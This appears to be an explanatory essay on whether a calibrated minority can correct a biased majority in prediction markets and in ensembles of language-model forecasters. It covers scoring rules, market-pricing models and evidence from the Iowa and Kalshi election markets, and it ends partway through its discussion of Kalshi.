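# Whether a few calibrated members can correct a biased ensemble of AI forecasters

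## What is the claim about a calibrated minority?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out depending on a future event, such as an election. A contract's price serves as a forecast of that event, and these forecasts have a good record even though the traders are often neither representative of the public nor neutral about the outcome. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied trading on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, in the last month of the 2024 presidential campaign. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Customers who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who trailed in the market throughout and lost. Kalshi's prices still beat every poll-based forecast of the national race, the seven battleground states and nineteen Senate races.

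Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992) proposed the marginal-trader hypothesis in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* to explain the same puzzle in a small 1988 market at the University of Iowa, where each candidate's supporters favoured his shares but the price was still accurate. Marginal traders are those who regularly offer to buy or sell close to the current price. According to the hypothesis, a market can be accurate despite a biased majority because unbiased marginal traders set the price. Measures of bias describe the average trader, but prices depend on "marginal, not average, behavior". Marginal traders buy contracts that other people's biases have made too cheap and sell those that have become too expensive, profiting from the others' mistakes.

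For a long time this hypothesis was plausible but had little direct evidence. In *Wishes, expectations and actions*, Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) called the mix of irrational traders and accurate prices a "conundrum", offered the hypothesis as one answer and acknowledged that they had no direct test of it. Crane and Strumpf present their Kalshi data as the first direct confirmation in a major election market. But crowds may also do this well without any such minority. In *The wisdom of the few or the wisdom of the many*, students predicted their class's average exam mark, a task that leaves no room for marginal traders, and did about as well as the Iowa markets.

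If a few unbiased traders can correct a market price, perhaps a few good members can correct an ensemble of AI forecasters in which all the others share a bias. Developers of forecasting systems built on language models often combine answers from an ensemble, whose members are different models or separate runs of the same model. In the system that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes, a supervising model reconciles several forecasts of the same event, and a statistical adjustment follows. Other researchers borrow from markets more openly. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) had one model quote a probability while a second argued to shift it, and proposed this as an alternative to debates with human judges. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) let ten copies of a model trade with an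 automatic dealer. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) come close to the marginal-trader idea in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. Each model stakes a wager on its forecast, and the wager becomes its weight, so models that predict they will do worse than the rest should end up with little or no weight.

### Calibration, bias and random error

A forecast here is a probability. One outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability.

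In an invented example that I'll use from here on, a hundred members forecast a long series of events, half of which happen. Five members are calibrated because they give every event 50%. The other ninety-five give every event 70%, so they have a bias, or consistent error in one direction, of 20 percentage points.

Averaging reduces random error but not shared bias. Suppose the ninety-five forecasts varied around 70%, each typically by ten points and independently of the others. Their average would still be centered on 70%, but would typically vary by only about one point (ten divided by the square root of 95). The usual argument for the wisdom of crowds relies on errors falling on both sides of the truth, but here they fall on one side.

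The five good members use only the overall rate at which these events happen and no information about any particular event, so their forecasts are calibrated but quite uninformative. A forecaster that gave half the events a 90% chance and the rest 10% would be equally calibrated if the events happened at those rates, and its forecasts would be far more useful.

### Brier and log scores

Counting correct answers is a poor way to tell good forecasters from bad. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Researchers mostly use scores that depend on the exact probabilities forecasters give.

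The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 when the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 when it does not. Over events that happen half the time, that averages 0.29. A constant 50% scores 0.25 every time. In general, if an event has true probability *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

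*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part comes from the event's unpredictability. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who wants the best expected score should therefore report exactly what they believe. Scores with this property are called "strictly proper".

The log score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and closer to zero is better. A forecast of 70% scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not, an average of −0.78 in the standing example. The five calibrated members score ln 0.5 = −0.69. The log score penalizes confident misses more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event given 99% does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98, just short of the worst possible 1, while the log score is −4.6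 and falls without limit as the forecast approaches 100%.

For the 2024 national presidential race, Crane and Strumpf report Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 for four markets without tight betting limits and 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models. The models stayed near 50%, so they did about as well as a constant 50% forecast would have. All of these scores depend on a single result, though. Because Donald Trump won, any forecaster who had given him a higher probability would have scored better, whether or not the extra confidence was justified.

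A calibrated forecaster can also be less accurate than a biased one. Suppose half the events in a series have an 80% chance and half have a 20% chance, and a forecaster who can tell them apart gives 95% and 35%. Each forecast is 15 points too high, yet their average Brier score is about 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 of a calibrated forecaster who always gives 50%. In the standing example, the five calibrated members outscore the other ninety-five only because neither group knows anything about particular events. In a real ensemble, the calibrated members may not be the most accurate.

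### One member, one vote

The simplest way to combine the hundred forecasts is to take the mean:

(95 × 70% + 5 × 50%) / 100 = 69%.

The median, the middle forecast when all hundred are sorted, is 70%. So the five calibrated members lower the mean by one point and don't change the median. The mean's Brier score is 0.286, about a tenth of the way from the biased majority's 0.29 to the calibrated minority's 0.25. A larger ensemble would not help, because a thousand members in the same proportions also average 69%. Calibrated members would have to make up three quarters of the group to bring the mean down to 55%.

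### How a price becomes a forecast

Markets instead combine opinions through trading. The standard contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. It is worth 50 cents to someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance. That person expects to gain an average of 10 cents by buying at 40 cents, or 20 cents by selling at 70 cents, and 50 cents is the only price at which they have no reason to trade. This is why people read a price of 50 cents as a probability of 50%.

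This reading of market prices is a convenient approximation. Crane and Strumpf write that markets "are not averaging mechanisms". They cite the economist Charles Manski, who showed that the link between the price and traders' beliefs depends on how both beliefs and money are distributed. Prices can also be systematically biased. Page and Clemen (2013) found that they were reasonably well calibrated when an event was near, but when it was far off they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones.

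Most exchanges use an order book. Traders post bids (say, to buy ten contracts at 48 cents) or asks (to sell ten at 52), and these offers wait in two queues, best price first. A trade happens when someone accepts the best waiting offer. If buyers take everything on sale at 52 cents, the next contract costs 53, unless someone posts a new ask at 52. A trader who keeps posting new asks at 52 holds the price there until their money runs out. This is the most concrete form of the marginal trader's influence, and it doesn't depend on how many people hold each opinion.

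A logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) market replaces the queues of an order book with an automatic dealer that always quotes a price and will trade at any time. Each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it, by a fixed formula. Because the formula is based on the log score, traders maximise their expected profit by trading on their true beliefs, as Begin and colleagues note. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that LMSR markets forecast more accurately than order-book markets, especially on questions that attracted little trading. This is probably in part because traders don't have to find someone to trade with.

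### One-sided and two-sided bias

The Iowa traders of 1988 were partisans of two rival candidates, so their bias was two-sided, with errors in opposite directions. The running example has one-sided bias, meaning that everyone who errs forecasts too high. Whether a calibrated minority can correct an AI ensemble depends largely on which kind of bias the ensemble has.

The reason is clearer if 48 members give 70%, 47 give 30%, and the same five give 50%. The mean is then 50.2% with or without the five, because the two camps almost cancel each other out. The median is exactly 50%, and the five now determine it because they are in the middle when the forecasts are sorted. This works without anyone identifying the five or giving them extra weight, as long as neither camp reaches fifty members.

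Similarly, in a market, optimists who would pay up to 70 cents can trade with pessimists who would sell for as little as 30. An unbiased trader can buy from the pessimists and sell to the optimists, repeatedly recovering the money spent. Forsythe and colleagues pictured their marginal traders working this way.

When the bias is one-sided, that trader has nobody to resell the contracts to. Ninety-five members want to buy at anything below 70 cents, and only the other five are willing to sell. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, a blog post in favour of such markets, argues that one-sided bias should correct itself too. If partisans hold a contract at 40 cents when informed people know that the chance is 80%, an informed buyer doubles their money on average and will keep buying until the price is right. The incentive is sound, but informed buyers must also be able to bet enough, and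 the same post concedes that a cap on bets can leave a known error uncorrected.

### What the minority would need

The first requirement is that the calibrated members have enough weight. In the standing example, the five would need three quarters of the total weight to pull a weighted mean down to 55%, so each would have to count 57 times as much as a biased member. Markets allow such unequal weights because some traders bring far more money than others. The economist Siemroth argues that wealthier traders also tend to be better informed, because people with more to invest gain more from research. A few rich traders can therefore push the price in the right direction even when traders' opinions are systematically biased.

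A member's weight has no effect unless the member has a reason to use it. In a market, the reason is profit: a trader who thinks a contract selling for 70 cents is worth 50 can expect to make 20 cents by selling it. An average provides no such incentive because its rule fixes each member's influence in advance, so an ensemble of models needs a substitute for the profit motive. Luo and colleagues use a payout that grows with a model's stake when the model does better than the others.

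Someone, or some rule, must also identify the calibrated members, which is difficult. Whenever an event in the standing example happens, the biased members score 0.09 and the calibrated ones 0.25, so the biased majority looks better on half of all questions. The members who deserve the weight can therefore be identified only from a track record. In a market, that record is the money each member has won and lost.

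Finally, the minority's errors have to differ from the majority's. The example assumes that the five minority members don't share the common bias. If they had forecast 65%, they could have brought the ensemble's forecast down only to 65%, even with complete control over it.

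## When can a few traders set the price on a single question?

How much money the five calibrated members need depends on how everyone in the market bets. Economists have worked out where the price settles under several assumptions about betting, and in the running example it ranges from 70% down to 50%. The models below mostly treat beliefs as fixed and cover one question at a time, so they leave out the possibility that accurate traders grow richer over many questions.

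### Traders who stake everything

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) gave the first formal analysis of prediction-market prices when traders disagree. Manski's traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain and not about how much they might lose. Each has a fixed budget and takes the price as given. Such a trader bets the whole budget on the event if they think it even slightly more likely than the price implies, and against it if they think it slightly less likely.

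Selling a contract at price π ties up 1 − π, because the seller receives π now and may owe $1 later. Suppose that the traders who believe more than π hold a share *S* of all the money. For each dollar in the market, they can buy *S*/π contracts and the rest can sell (1 − *S*)/(1 − π). These two quantities are equal only when

π = *S*.

In Manski's model, the price equals the share of money held by traders who assign the event a probability above the price. Manski first assumes that traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, so the price also equals the proportion of such traders. If rich and poor traders have different beliefs, the price still equals the share of money, but not necessarily the share of traders.

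Each of the hundred members starts with $1. At any price between 50 and 70 cents, the ninety-five want to buy, and their buying drives the price up to 70 cents, where they no longer care whether they buy. The five stake their $5 against the event. Selling a contract at 70 cents puts 30 cents at risk, so they can sell 16.7 contracts. The ninety-five need only $11.67 of their $95 to buy them all, so the price stays at 70 cents.

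To push the price below 70 cents, the five would have to sell more contracts than the ninety-five can afford. At 70 cents, the ninety-five's $95 buys 135.7 contracts, and selling that many ties up $40.71. The five therefore have no effect on the price until they hold 30% of the money in the market, or about $8.14 each. The price then falls quickly, to 60 cents when they hold two fifths of the money and 50 cents when they hold half, or $19 each. More money makes no further difference, because the five won't sell below 50 cents.

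Watching the price does not necessarily help the majority. Manski shows that his result still holds if traders move their beliefs toward the price, as long as no one's belief crosses it. Suppose the five hold two fifths of the money and the price is 60%. If the ninety-five moved their belief halfway to the price, to 65%, they would still spend all their money buying at 60 cents, and the price would not move.

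Manski himself was concerned about people who read prices as average beliefs. In his model, a price of 70% is compatible with any average belief between 49% and 91%, depending on how opinions are spread. The gap is small in the running example, where the price is 70% and the average belief is 69%.

### Traders who hold something back

Few people would stake everything they have on a one-point disagreement with the price. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies more careful traders, who follow the Kelly criterion and bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. On a logarithmic scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so a Kelly bettor always keeps some money back unless they are certain of the outcome. They stake more the further the price is from their belief. At price π, a buyer who believes the probability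 is *p* stakes the fraction (*p* − π)/(1 − π) of their wealth, and a seller stakes (π − *p*)/π.

If everyone bets this way, buying and selling balance when the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. If all traders have equal wealth, this is the simple average, which is 69% in the running example. At this price, each of the ninety-five traders stakes about 3% of their money and each of the other five stakes about 28%, because the five disagree with the price by 19 points and the ninety-five by one point.

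The two models treat a growing minority quite differently:

| Share of all money held by the five | Price if everyone stakes everything | Price if everyone follows Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 69% |
| 30% | 70% | 64% |
| 40% | 60% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 50% | 55% |

When traders bet by the Kelly rule, a minority with any money has some influence on the price, but it never sets the price alone. Even when the five traders in the minority hold three quarters of the money, a quarter of the original error remains.

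A trader's influence on the price depends on how boldly they bet as well as how much money they have. Many gamblers bet only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full Kelly amount on a compromise between one's own belief and the market price, and that a trader's weight in the price is then their wealth multiplied by that fraction. If the ninety-five bet a tenth of the Kelly amount while the five bet all of it, the price in the standing example drops to 63% with no change in anyone's wealth. If the five bet a tenth and the ninety-five bet in full, the price rises to 69.9%, so a calibrated minority can lose what little influence it has by deferring to the market.

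### The reply to Manski

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) wrote *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* in response to an earlier version of Manski's paper. They derived the same wealth-weighted mean and argued that Manski's all-or-nothing traders are a special case, a "worst-case scenario". For most kinds of risk-averse trader, the amount bet grows roughly in proportion to the difference between the trader's belief and the price, as long as beliefs lie within 10 or 20 points of the price, so prices come out close to the mean belief. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs were spread evenly over a ten-point range, the price was typically within a percentage point of the mean belief.

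They also looked for evidence of what traders believe, which is scarce. On the eve of the 2004 presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush the more likely winner. Under every combination of assumptions they tried, these two facts implied an average belief between 54% and 59%. They got a more direct measure from Probability Football, a free contest in which about 1,320 people estimated each team's chance of winning each game. Market prices on the same games were close to the average estimate. Where prices and estimates differed, prices were further from 50%, which is what very cautious traders would produce and the opposite of what Manski's model predicts.

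Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, reached much the same conclusion. When traders were about as risk-averse as economists usually estimate and their beliefs clustered around a single peak, the price was very near their mean belief.

This is a fairly convincing defence of reading prices as average opinion, but it does little for the marginal-trader hypothesis. If the price matches the average belief and that belief is 19 points too high, the price is also 19 points too high. In the standing example, the whole dispute is over whether the price is 69% or 70%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz recognise the problem. They write that if something outside the market, such as loyalty to the Red Sox, draws more bettors to one side, an accurate price also requires enough traders on the other side, either profit-seekers or people who just want some action at the lowest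 cost. Crane and Strumpf deny that markets average beliefs, yet their own formal model adopts the benchmark in which the price is the mean belief weighted by dollars. In that model, the profit-motivated traders' share of the dollars keeps prices accurate.

### A minority that cannot run out of money

The price reaches 50% if the five traders are risk-neutral and have unlimited funds, because they will sell at any price above 50 cents and can always meet the demand.

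In practice, "unlimited" means enough money to outlast everyone else. If the ninety-five stake everything, they can buy 190 contracts at 50 cents, and the five need $95 to sell that many. Each additional biased trader with a dollar to stake raises that amount by a dollar. If the ninety-five are Kelly bettors instead, each stakes only 40% of their money at that price, and the five need only $38. The best case for the hypothesis is that the informed traders stake everything while the others bet cautiously, and even then each of the five needs more than seven times as much money as a typical member.

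The five must also compete with each other. If they acted as one, they would profit more by leaving the error in place. By holding the price just below 70 cents, they could sell the all-in majority about 136 contracts worth 50 cents each and expect to gain roughly $27, whereas at 50 cents they expect to gain nothing. The price falls to 50 cents only because each of them can take business from the others by offering a slightly lower price. Manski, and Beygelzimer and colleagues, build in this competition by assuming that no trader considers their own effect on the price.

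### Two camps of partisans

A small minority can do much more when the bias is two-sided. If 50 of Manski's risk-neutral traders, with $1 each, believe 90%, 45 believe 10% and the same five believe 50%, the price is 50%. At 50 cents, the optimists' $50 buys 100 contracts and the pessimists' $45 sells 90. The five have $5, exactly enough to sell the other ten. Without them, the price would be 52.6%.

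The five succeed because they only have to cover the difference between the amounts the two camps bet. At a price of 50 cents, a minority can offset an imbalance as large as its own budget. If there were 60 optimists and 35 pessimists, the imbalance would be $25, more than the five could offset, and the price would be 60 cents.

But the simple average does nearly as well in the first of these cases. Without any trading, the mean of the hundred beliefs is 52%, two points from the truth. A market that gets the right answer from two opposed camps is therefore only weak evidence that its good traders could overcome a bias everyone else shares.

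Even this easy case depends on the camps being balanced at the correct price. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, showed that when risk-neutral traders have limited money and start from different beliefs, the price reacts too little to new information. Suppose news doubles the odds of the event, and everyone understands it correctly. The optimists move from 90% to 94.7%, the pessimists from 10% to 18.2%, and the five from 50% to 66.7%, which is now the correct probability. The price moves only to 55%. At 66.7 cents, the optimists' money would buy fewer contracts than before, while the pessimists could sell many more because each sale ties up only 33.3 cents. The five cannot buy enough to make up the difference. Here the mean belief, 58.9%, is closer to the correct probability than the price is.

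### Trading with an automatic dealer

So far traders have dealt with one another rather than with the automatic dealer of an LMSR market. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, presented this kind of market as a way to obtain a forecast from one person or from a whole group at no greater cost. The dealer keeps count of the contracts it has sold that pay if the event happens (*q*₁) and those that pay if it does not (*q*₂). It then computes

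*C* = *b* · ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*)).

A trader pays the amount by which their purchase increases *C*. The price of the next contract on the event is

exp(*q*₁/*b*) / (exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*)).

The operator chooses *b*, which controls how much trading it takes to move the price. Begin and colleagues set *b* to 100 in their markets of language models, a value that also works well for an example.

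Suppose the price stands at 70%. To bring it down to 50%, the five buy 84.7 contracts that pay if the event does not happen. The first costs about 30 cents and the last about 50, for a total of $33.6. The contracts pay $84.7 half the time, so they are worth $42.4 on average, and the five expect to gain $8.7.

The ninety-five can undo this by buying 84.7 contracts on the event. That costs them $51.1 for contracts that are also worth $42.4, so they lose $8.7 on average. But they believe the event has a 70% chance, which would make the contracts worth $59.3, so they expect to earn $8.2 by pushing the price back up. Both sides are therefore happy to trade again. The dealer has sold equal numbers of both contracts and has taken in exactly what it will pay out. In effect, the two groups have bet with each other at about 60 cents.

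The forecast is 50% if the question closes just after the five have traded, and 70% if it closes after the ninety-five have. With repeated trading, the outcome depends on which side runs out of money first. If each member starts with $100, the five can push the price down to 50% fourteen times, and the ninety-five can push it back up 185 times. If both sides always move the price the full distance, the five need about 40% of all the money to last as long as the ninety-five.

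*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) shows that in a family of markets that includes the LMSR, traders with the same belief have the same combined effect as a single trader with their combined budget. Several small informed traders can therefore correct a price as well as one large trader can, but the budgets of misinformed traders add up in the same way. In the standing example, each of the five needs $6.73 to pull the price down once, while each of the ninety-five needs only 54 cents to push it back.

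### Repeated trading and the dealer's opening price

Sethi and Vaughan (2015), in *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers*, proved that if risk-averse traders keep returning to such a dealer, the price eventually settles. The final price depends on who traded first, but often only slightly. In one of their examples, two traders who believed 20% and 90% ended at a price of 59% or 58%, depending on the order. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, proved that for a common type of risk-averse trader, the effect of the order fades as the number of traders grows. They also cite a proof that risk-neutral traders with limited budgets bring an LMSR price to the median belief, which is 70% in the running example.

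Sethi and Vaughan found in simulations that when traders are risk-averse, the final price is close to a weighted mean of the traders' beliefs and the dealer's opening price. Each trader's belief is weighted by their budget, and the opening price is weighted by the most the dealer could lose. With *b* = 100 and an opening price of 50%, that maximum loss is $69.3. If the hundred members have only $1 each, the dealer has about two fifths of the total weight, and the approximation gives a final price of 61%. If they have $100 each, it gives 68.9%.

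So in a small market, a calibrated opening price may correct the bias more effectively than any calibrated trader. It does so in the standing example because the dealer's opening price of 50% happens to match the share of events that occur. For events that occur one time in ten, opening at 50% would itself be a large error.

A large *b* also limits what misinformed traders can do. According to *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014), their budgets limit how much error they can add to the forecast.

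In an LMSR market with *b* = 100, pushing the price from 50% to 70% costs $51.1. If the event then does not happen, the log score is worse by 0.511, which is the money spent divided by *b*. Raising *b* makes each dollar from a biased trader less harmful and each dollar from a calibrated trader less useful, in the same proportion.

Small budgets also keep traders from fully expressing their opinions. With $1 each and *b* = 100, the five can move the price only from 70% to 66.6% before their money runs out. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in four projects where scientists bet on whether published experiments would replicate. Budgets were tight, and traders moved prices only part of the way toward what they seemed to believe. In the study's main market, each trader had 1,000 points and *b* was 150, so moving a price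 from 70% to 50% would have taken only about 50 points.

### Informed traders and noise traders

Informed traders need someone to trade with. Crane and Strumpf cite a theorem by Milgrom and Stokey that rational traders who start from the same beliefs would not trade with one another. Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) is the standard account of how less rational traders solve this problem. In Kyle's market, an informed trader knows something about the asset's value, noise traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sees only the total flow of orders and sets the price based on it.

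The informed trader buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high, but does so gradually, because a sudden large order would reveal the information. Trading when noise traders are most active is better because their orders help hide the informed trader's. The informed trader profits from noise traders' losses, so more noise trading can attract more informed trading.

Bossaerts and colleagues looked for such traders in an LMSR market on world events and finance that ran for eighteen months and paid out about £70,000. They reasoned that a trader with a firm view will push the price back whenever it drifts from where that trader last left it. They labelled traders who did this consistently "price-sensitive" and found that their trades improved the forecasts, with larger trades improving them more. Everyone else's trades, taken together, made the forecasts worse, as Kyle's model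 would suggest. The researchers found the same pattern in the replication markets.

This is good evidence that a subset of traders supplies much of the information in a price, but it does not show that they can remove a one-sided bias. The researchers measured whether prices were higher in markets where the event happened than in those where it did not, and the result would be the same if every price were 20 points higher. It was also hard to predict who the informed traders would be. The person who was price-sensitive in the most markets was price-sensitive in 64 but not in 42 others.

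Kyle's noise traders also differ from the ninety-five in that their orders are random and cancel out on average, whereas the ninety-five always buy when the price is below 70 cents. A market maker like Kyle's who knew this would expect the buying, learn nothing from it and leave the price at 50%. The market maker's knowledge of the bias would then correct it without the five. An LMSR dealer cannot do this because it treats every order alike.

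### Why traders leave errors uncorrected

Even traders who recognise an error and have money may not bet enough to remove it. One reason, described in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, 1990), is that an error can grow before it shrinks, and a trader who has to sell in the meantime will lose money despite being right.

Suppose the five bet against the event at 30 cents a contract when the price was 70%. If the ninety-five become more excited and the price rises to 80%, those contracts are worth only 20 cents, a loss of a third. A trader who can wait for the outcome still expects to receive 50 cents, but one who knows they will need the money sooner does not, and so bets less. De Long and colleagues showed that prices can stay wrong for this reason alone. In their model, noise traders can even earn more than informed ones, because they take on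 more of the risk they create.

This risk is smaller in prediction markets than in stock markets because every contract has an end date. It should matter little for an election next week and more for a question that will take years to resolve.

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, added that many professional traders invest other people's money. Their clients can't easily tell a bad trader from a good one who is temporarily losing, so they judge by recent results. In the example above, when the price falls from 30 cents to 20, clients see that they have lost a third of their money and ask for the rest back. But the average return from buying the contract, which is worth 50 cents, has risen from 67% to 150%. The traders best able to correct the price therefore lose their funding just when the error is largest. A legal cap on bets, such as PredictIt's limit of $850 per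 contract, also restricts how much money traders can use to correct an error, however patient they are.

When the traders are computer programs, the operator can avoid these limits. Yu and colleagues note that in such artificial markets somebody has to set each trader's wealth and risk tolerance. The operator could lower the price to 50% by giving the five members $19 each, or by raising their risk tolerance and lowering the others', but would first have to know which five to favour.

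## Did a minority of traders keep real markets accurate?

Real markets have no operator who gives the best traders more money, so any minority that keeps prices accurate has to do so with the money its members bring or win. Researchers with complete trading records have looked for such minorities and found plausible ones on the Iowa Electronic Markets, on Kalshi and on Polymarket, an offshore exchange. It is much harder to show that prices would have been wrong without these traders.

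### The 22 marginal traders in Iowa

Forsythe and colleagues ran their market from June 1988 until the morning after that year's presidential election. Only members of the University of Iowa could join, and 192 did, investing $4,967 in total. For $2.50, a trader bought a bundle containing one share in each candidate. After the election, each share paid $2.50 times the fraction of the vote its candidate received, so prices were forecasts of vote shares rather than probabilities of winning. A price of $1.33 for a share in George Bush implied that he would get 53.2% of the vote.

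Bush did get 53.2% of the vote. Counting only the two main candidates, prices on the eve of the election implied that he would beat Michael Dukakis by 8.13 points, and he won by 7.87. The last polls from six major organisations put his lead between 4.2 and 11.6 points. The traders do not seem to have been copying the polls, because new polls had no measurable effect on prices once the researchers excluded one August day, when a surprising poll came out just as students returned to campus and trading picked up.

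These traders were partisan. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis's supporters thought he had done better than Bush, but only 22% of Bush's supporters agreed. They also traded on these opinions. Traders who thought Bush had won the first debate raised the Bush portion of their holdings by about five percentage points, while those who thought Dukakis had won cut it by four. On a typical day, Bush's supporters bought about one more Bush share than they sold, and Dukakis's supporters sold 1.6 more than they bought.

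To find out who might have corrected these errors, the researchers searched the computer's log of every offer. They looked for days on which a trader either had an offer waiting within two cents of the last price at the end of the day, or had made an offer that someone else accepted. They counted anyone with at least three such days between October 18 and November 7 as a marginal trader. People who only accepted other people's offers did not qualify, because someone who buys at $1.00 might have been willing to pay $1.01 or $1.50, and the log doesn't record the most they would have paid.

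Twenty-two traders met the definition. All 22 were men, and they had invested $56 each on average, compared with $21 for the other 170 traders. Their median annualised return was 9.6%, while the others' was zero. They had political preferences like everyone else, but the researchers found no significant sign that those preferences affected their trading.

The evidence that the marginal traders were unbiased is thin, however. Among the other 170 traders, Bush's supporters bought 1.2 more Bush shares a day than they sold, and Dukakis's supporters sold 1.5 more than they bought, a gap of 2.7 shares. Among the marginal traders the gap was only 0.6, but there were so few of them that the estimate had a standard error of more than two shares, so the researchers could easily have missed a bias as large as the other traders'. In Dukakis shares, the marginal traders' gap was 2.5 a day, close to the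 others' 3.0, though it was a smaller fraction of their trading because they traded more.

Some of the other findings follow partly from how marginal traders are defined. On 52 of 64 days without major news, the marginal traders bought Bush shares as the price fell or sold them as it rose, as someone holding a price in place would. But other people accept a waiting bid when they want to sell, so anyone who trades through waiting offers tends to buy as the price falls, whatever they believe. Such traders also get slightly better prices than those who accept offers, which would raise their returns.

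Forsythe and colleagues call their definition "somewhat arbitrary", but the results held up when they required two to five days instead of three, or offers within one cent instead of two. They also manually excluded one trader who met the definition. This trader had sold every Bush and Dukakis share to buy shares in Jesse Jackson, which were worthless by then, to "send a message to Jesse". The exclusion was sensible, but it removed someone who was plainly not trading on a forecast from a group whose lack of bias was in question.

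The researchers considered two other explanations for the market's accuracy. One was luck, which they rejected because they had since run seven more election markets, in the United States, Germany, Denmark and Turkey, and six of the seven had forecast well. The exception was a market on an Illinois Senate race, which attracted little trading.

The other possibility was that the two camps' biases happened to cancel. Forsythe and colleagues argued that the camps were the wrong size for this. By election day, Bush's supporters were 46.7% of the traders and held 49.7% of the market's value, yet Bush won 53.2% of the vote. This would be a good argument if each camp's share of the money became its candidate's forecast, but it fails if supporters start from a sensible forecast and shade it toward their own side. Suppose that Bush's supporters all expected him to get 56% and Dukakis's supporters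 all expected him to get 50%. The almost even split of money, which the researchers cite against cancellation, would then make the biases cancel and give an average forecast of about 53%, very close to the result.

The Iowa data cannot show whether the 22 marginal traders corrected the price or whether it would have been about right anyway, because nobody tested what the price would be without them.

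### Posting offers and accepting them

*Suckers are Born but Markets are Made* (Oliven and Rietz, 1995) later examined 5,858 orders in a 1992 presidential market, one of the Iowa markets, for mistakes that don't depend on a trader's view of the election. The market's contracts came in pairs that always paid $1 in total, and anyone could buy a pair from the exchange for $1 or sell a pair back at the same price. A trader who wanted one contract could buy it directly, or buy a pair and sell the other contract.

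Buying a contract directly should cost the same as buying a pair and selling the other contract, but often it doesn't. *Peering into the Black Box* (Gruca and Rietz, 2023) gives an example from the eve of the 2020 election, when a contract on Joe Biden cost 90.5 cents. A trader could instead have bought a pair for $1 and sold the Donald Trump contract for 10.9 cents, getting the Biden contract for 89.1 cents.

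Oliven and Rietz found that in 1992, traders who accepted existing offers took the worse of the two prices 37.7% of the time. Traders who posted a new best offer made the equivalent mistake only 5.39% of the time. They did this by posting a bid that raised the combined bids for a pair above $1, or an asking price that lowered the combined asking prices below $1, which let someone else make a riskless profit. Prices on the eve of the election still missed the candidates' vote shares by only 0.2 points on average, while major polls missed by 1.2 to 3.8 points. Oliven and Rietz explain this accuracy by arguing that people who post offers set the prices at which everyone else trades. Careless traders therefore mostly bought and sold at prices that more careful traders had chosen.

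Gruca and Rietz found much the same among the 355 active traders in Iowa's 2020 market. Traders who accepted offers took the worse price 39.65% of the time, and those who posted a new best offer made the equivalent mistake 7.66% of the time. Traders exchanged contracts worth more than $71,000 and lost at most $590 in total by taking the worse price.

One trader, using a computer program, kept the two contracts' prices in line with each other almost single-handedly. When someone's offer made a riskless profit possible, the program usually started trading within about six seconds. It earned $186.52 over the whole market. This is the clearest case in the Iowa research of one participant correcting prices for everyone. The correction was unusually easy, because one of each contract together was worth exactly $1 whoever won, so the program risked almost nothing.

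Correcting a biased forecast is riskier, and following these rules doesn't help. In the standing example, the ninety-five could trade at 70 cents for the event and 30 cents against it. Those prices add up to $1 and break no rule, but the forecast is still 20 points too high. The Iowa error rates show that people who post offers set more consistent prices than people who accept them, but not that the people posting offers were better calibrated.

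Gruca and Rietz also doubt that careful traders form a separate group. Most people who placed more than a few orders broke the rules on some and followed them on others. Apart from a handful of extremely active traders, those who traded more did no better. Similarly, Bossaerts and colleagues found that being an informed trader on one question in their markets did little to predict being one on the next. The marginal traders may therefore be different people at different times, not a fixed minority.

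### Casual and heavy traders on Kalshi

The Iowa traders had very little at stake, but Kalshi's customers spent $338 million on election contracts in the month before the 2024 election. Crane and Strumpf had records of all their trades. Kalshi's lead over the poll-based models was largest where people bet the most money. In the seven battleground states, Kalshi averaged a Brier score of 0.182, against 0.213 and 0.230 for the two models that covered them. In the Senate races, where people bet less, Kalshi scored 0.090 and the better model scored 0.094.

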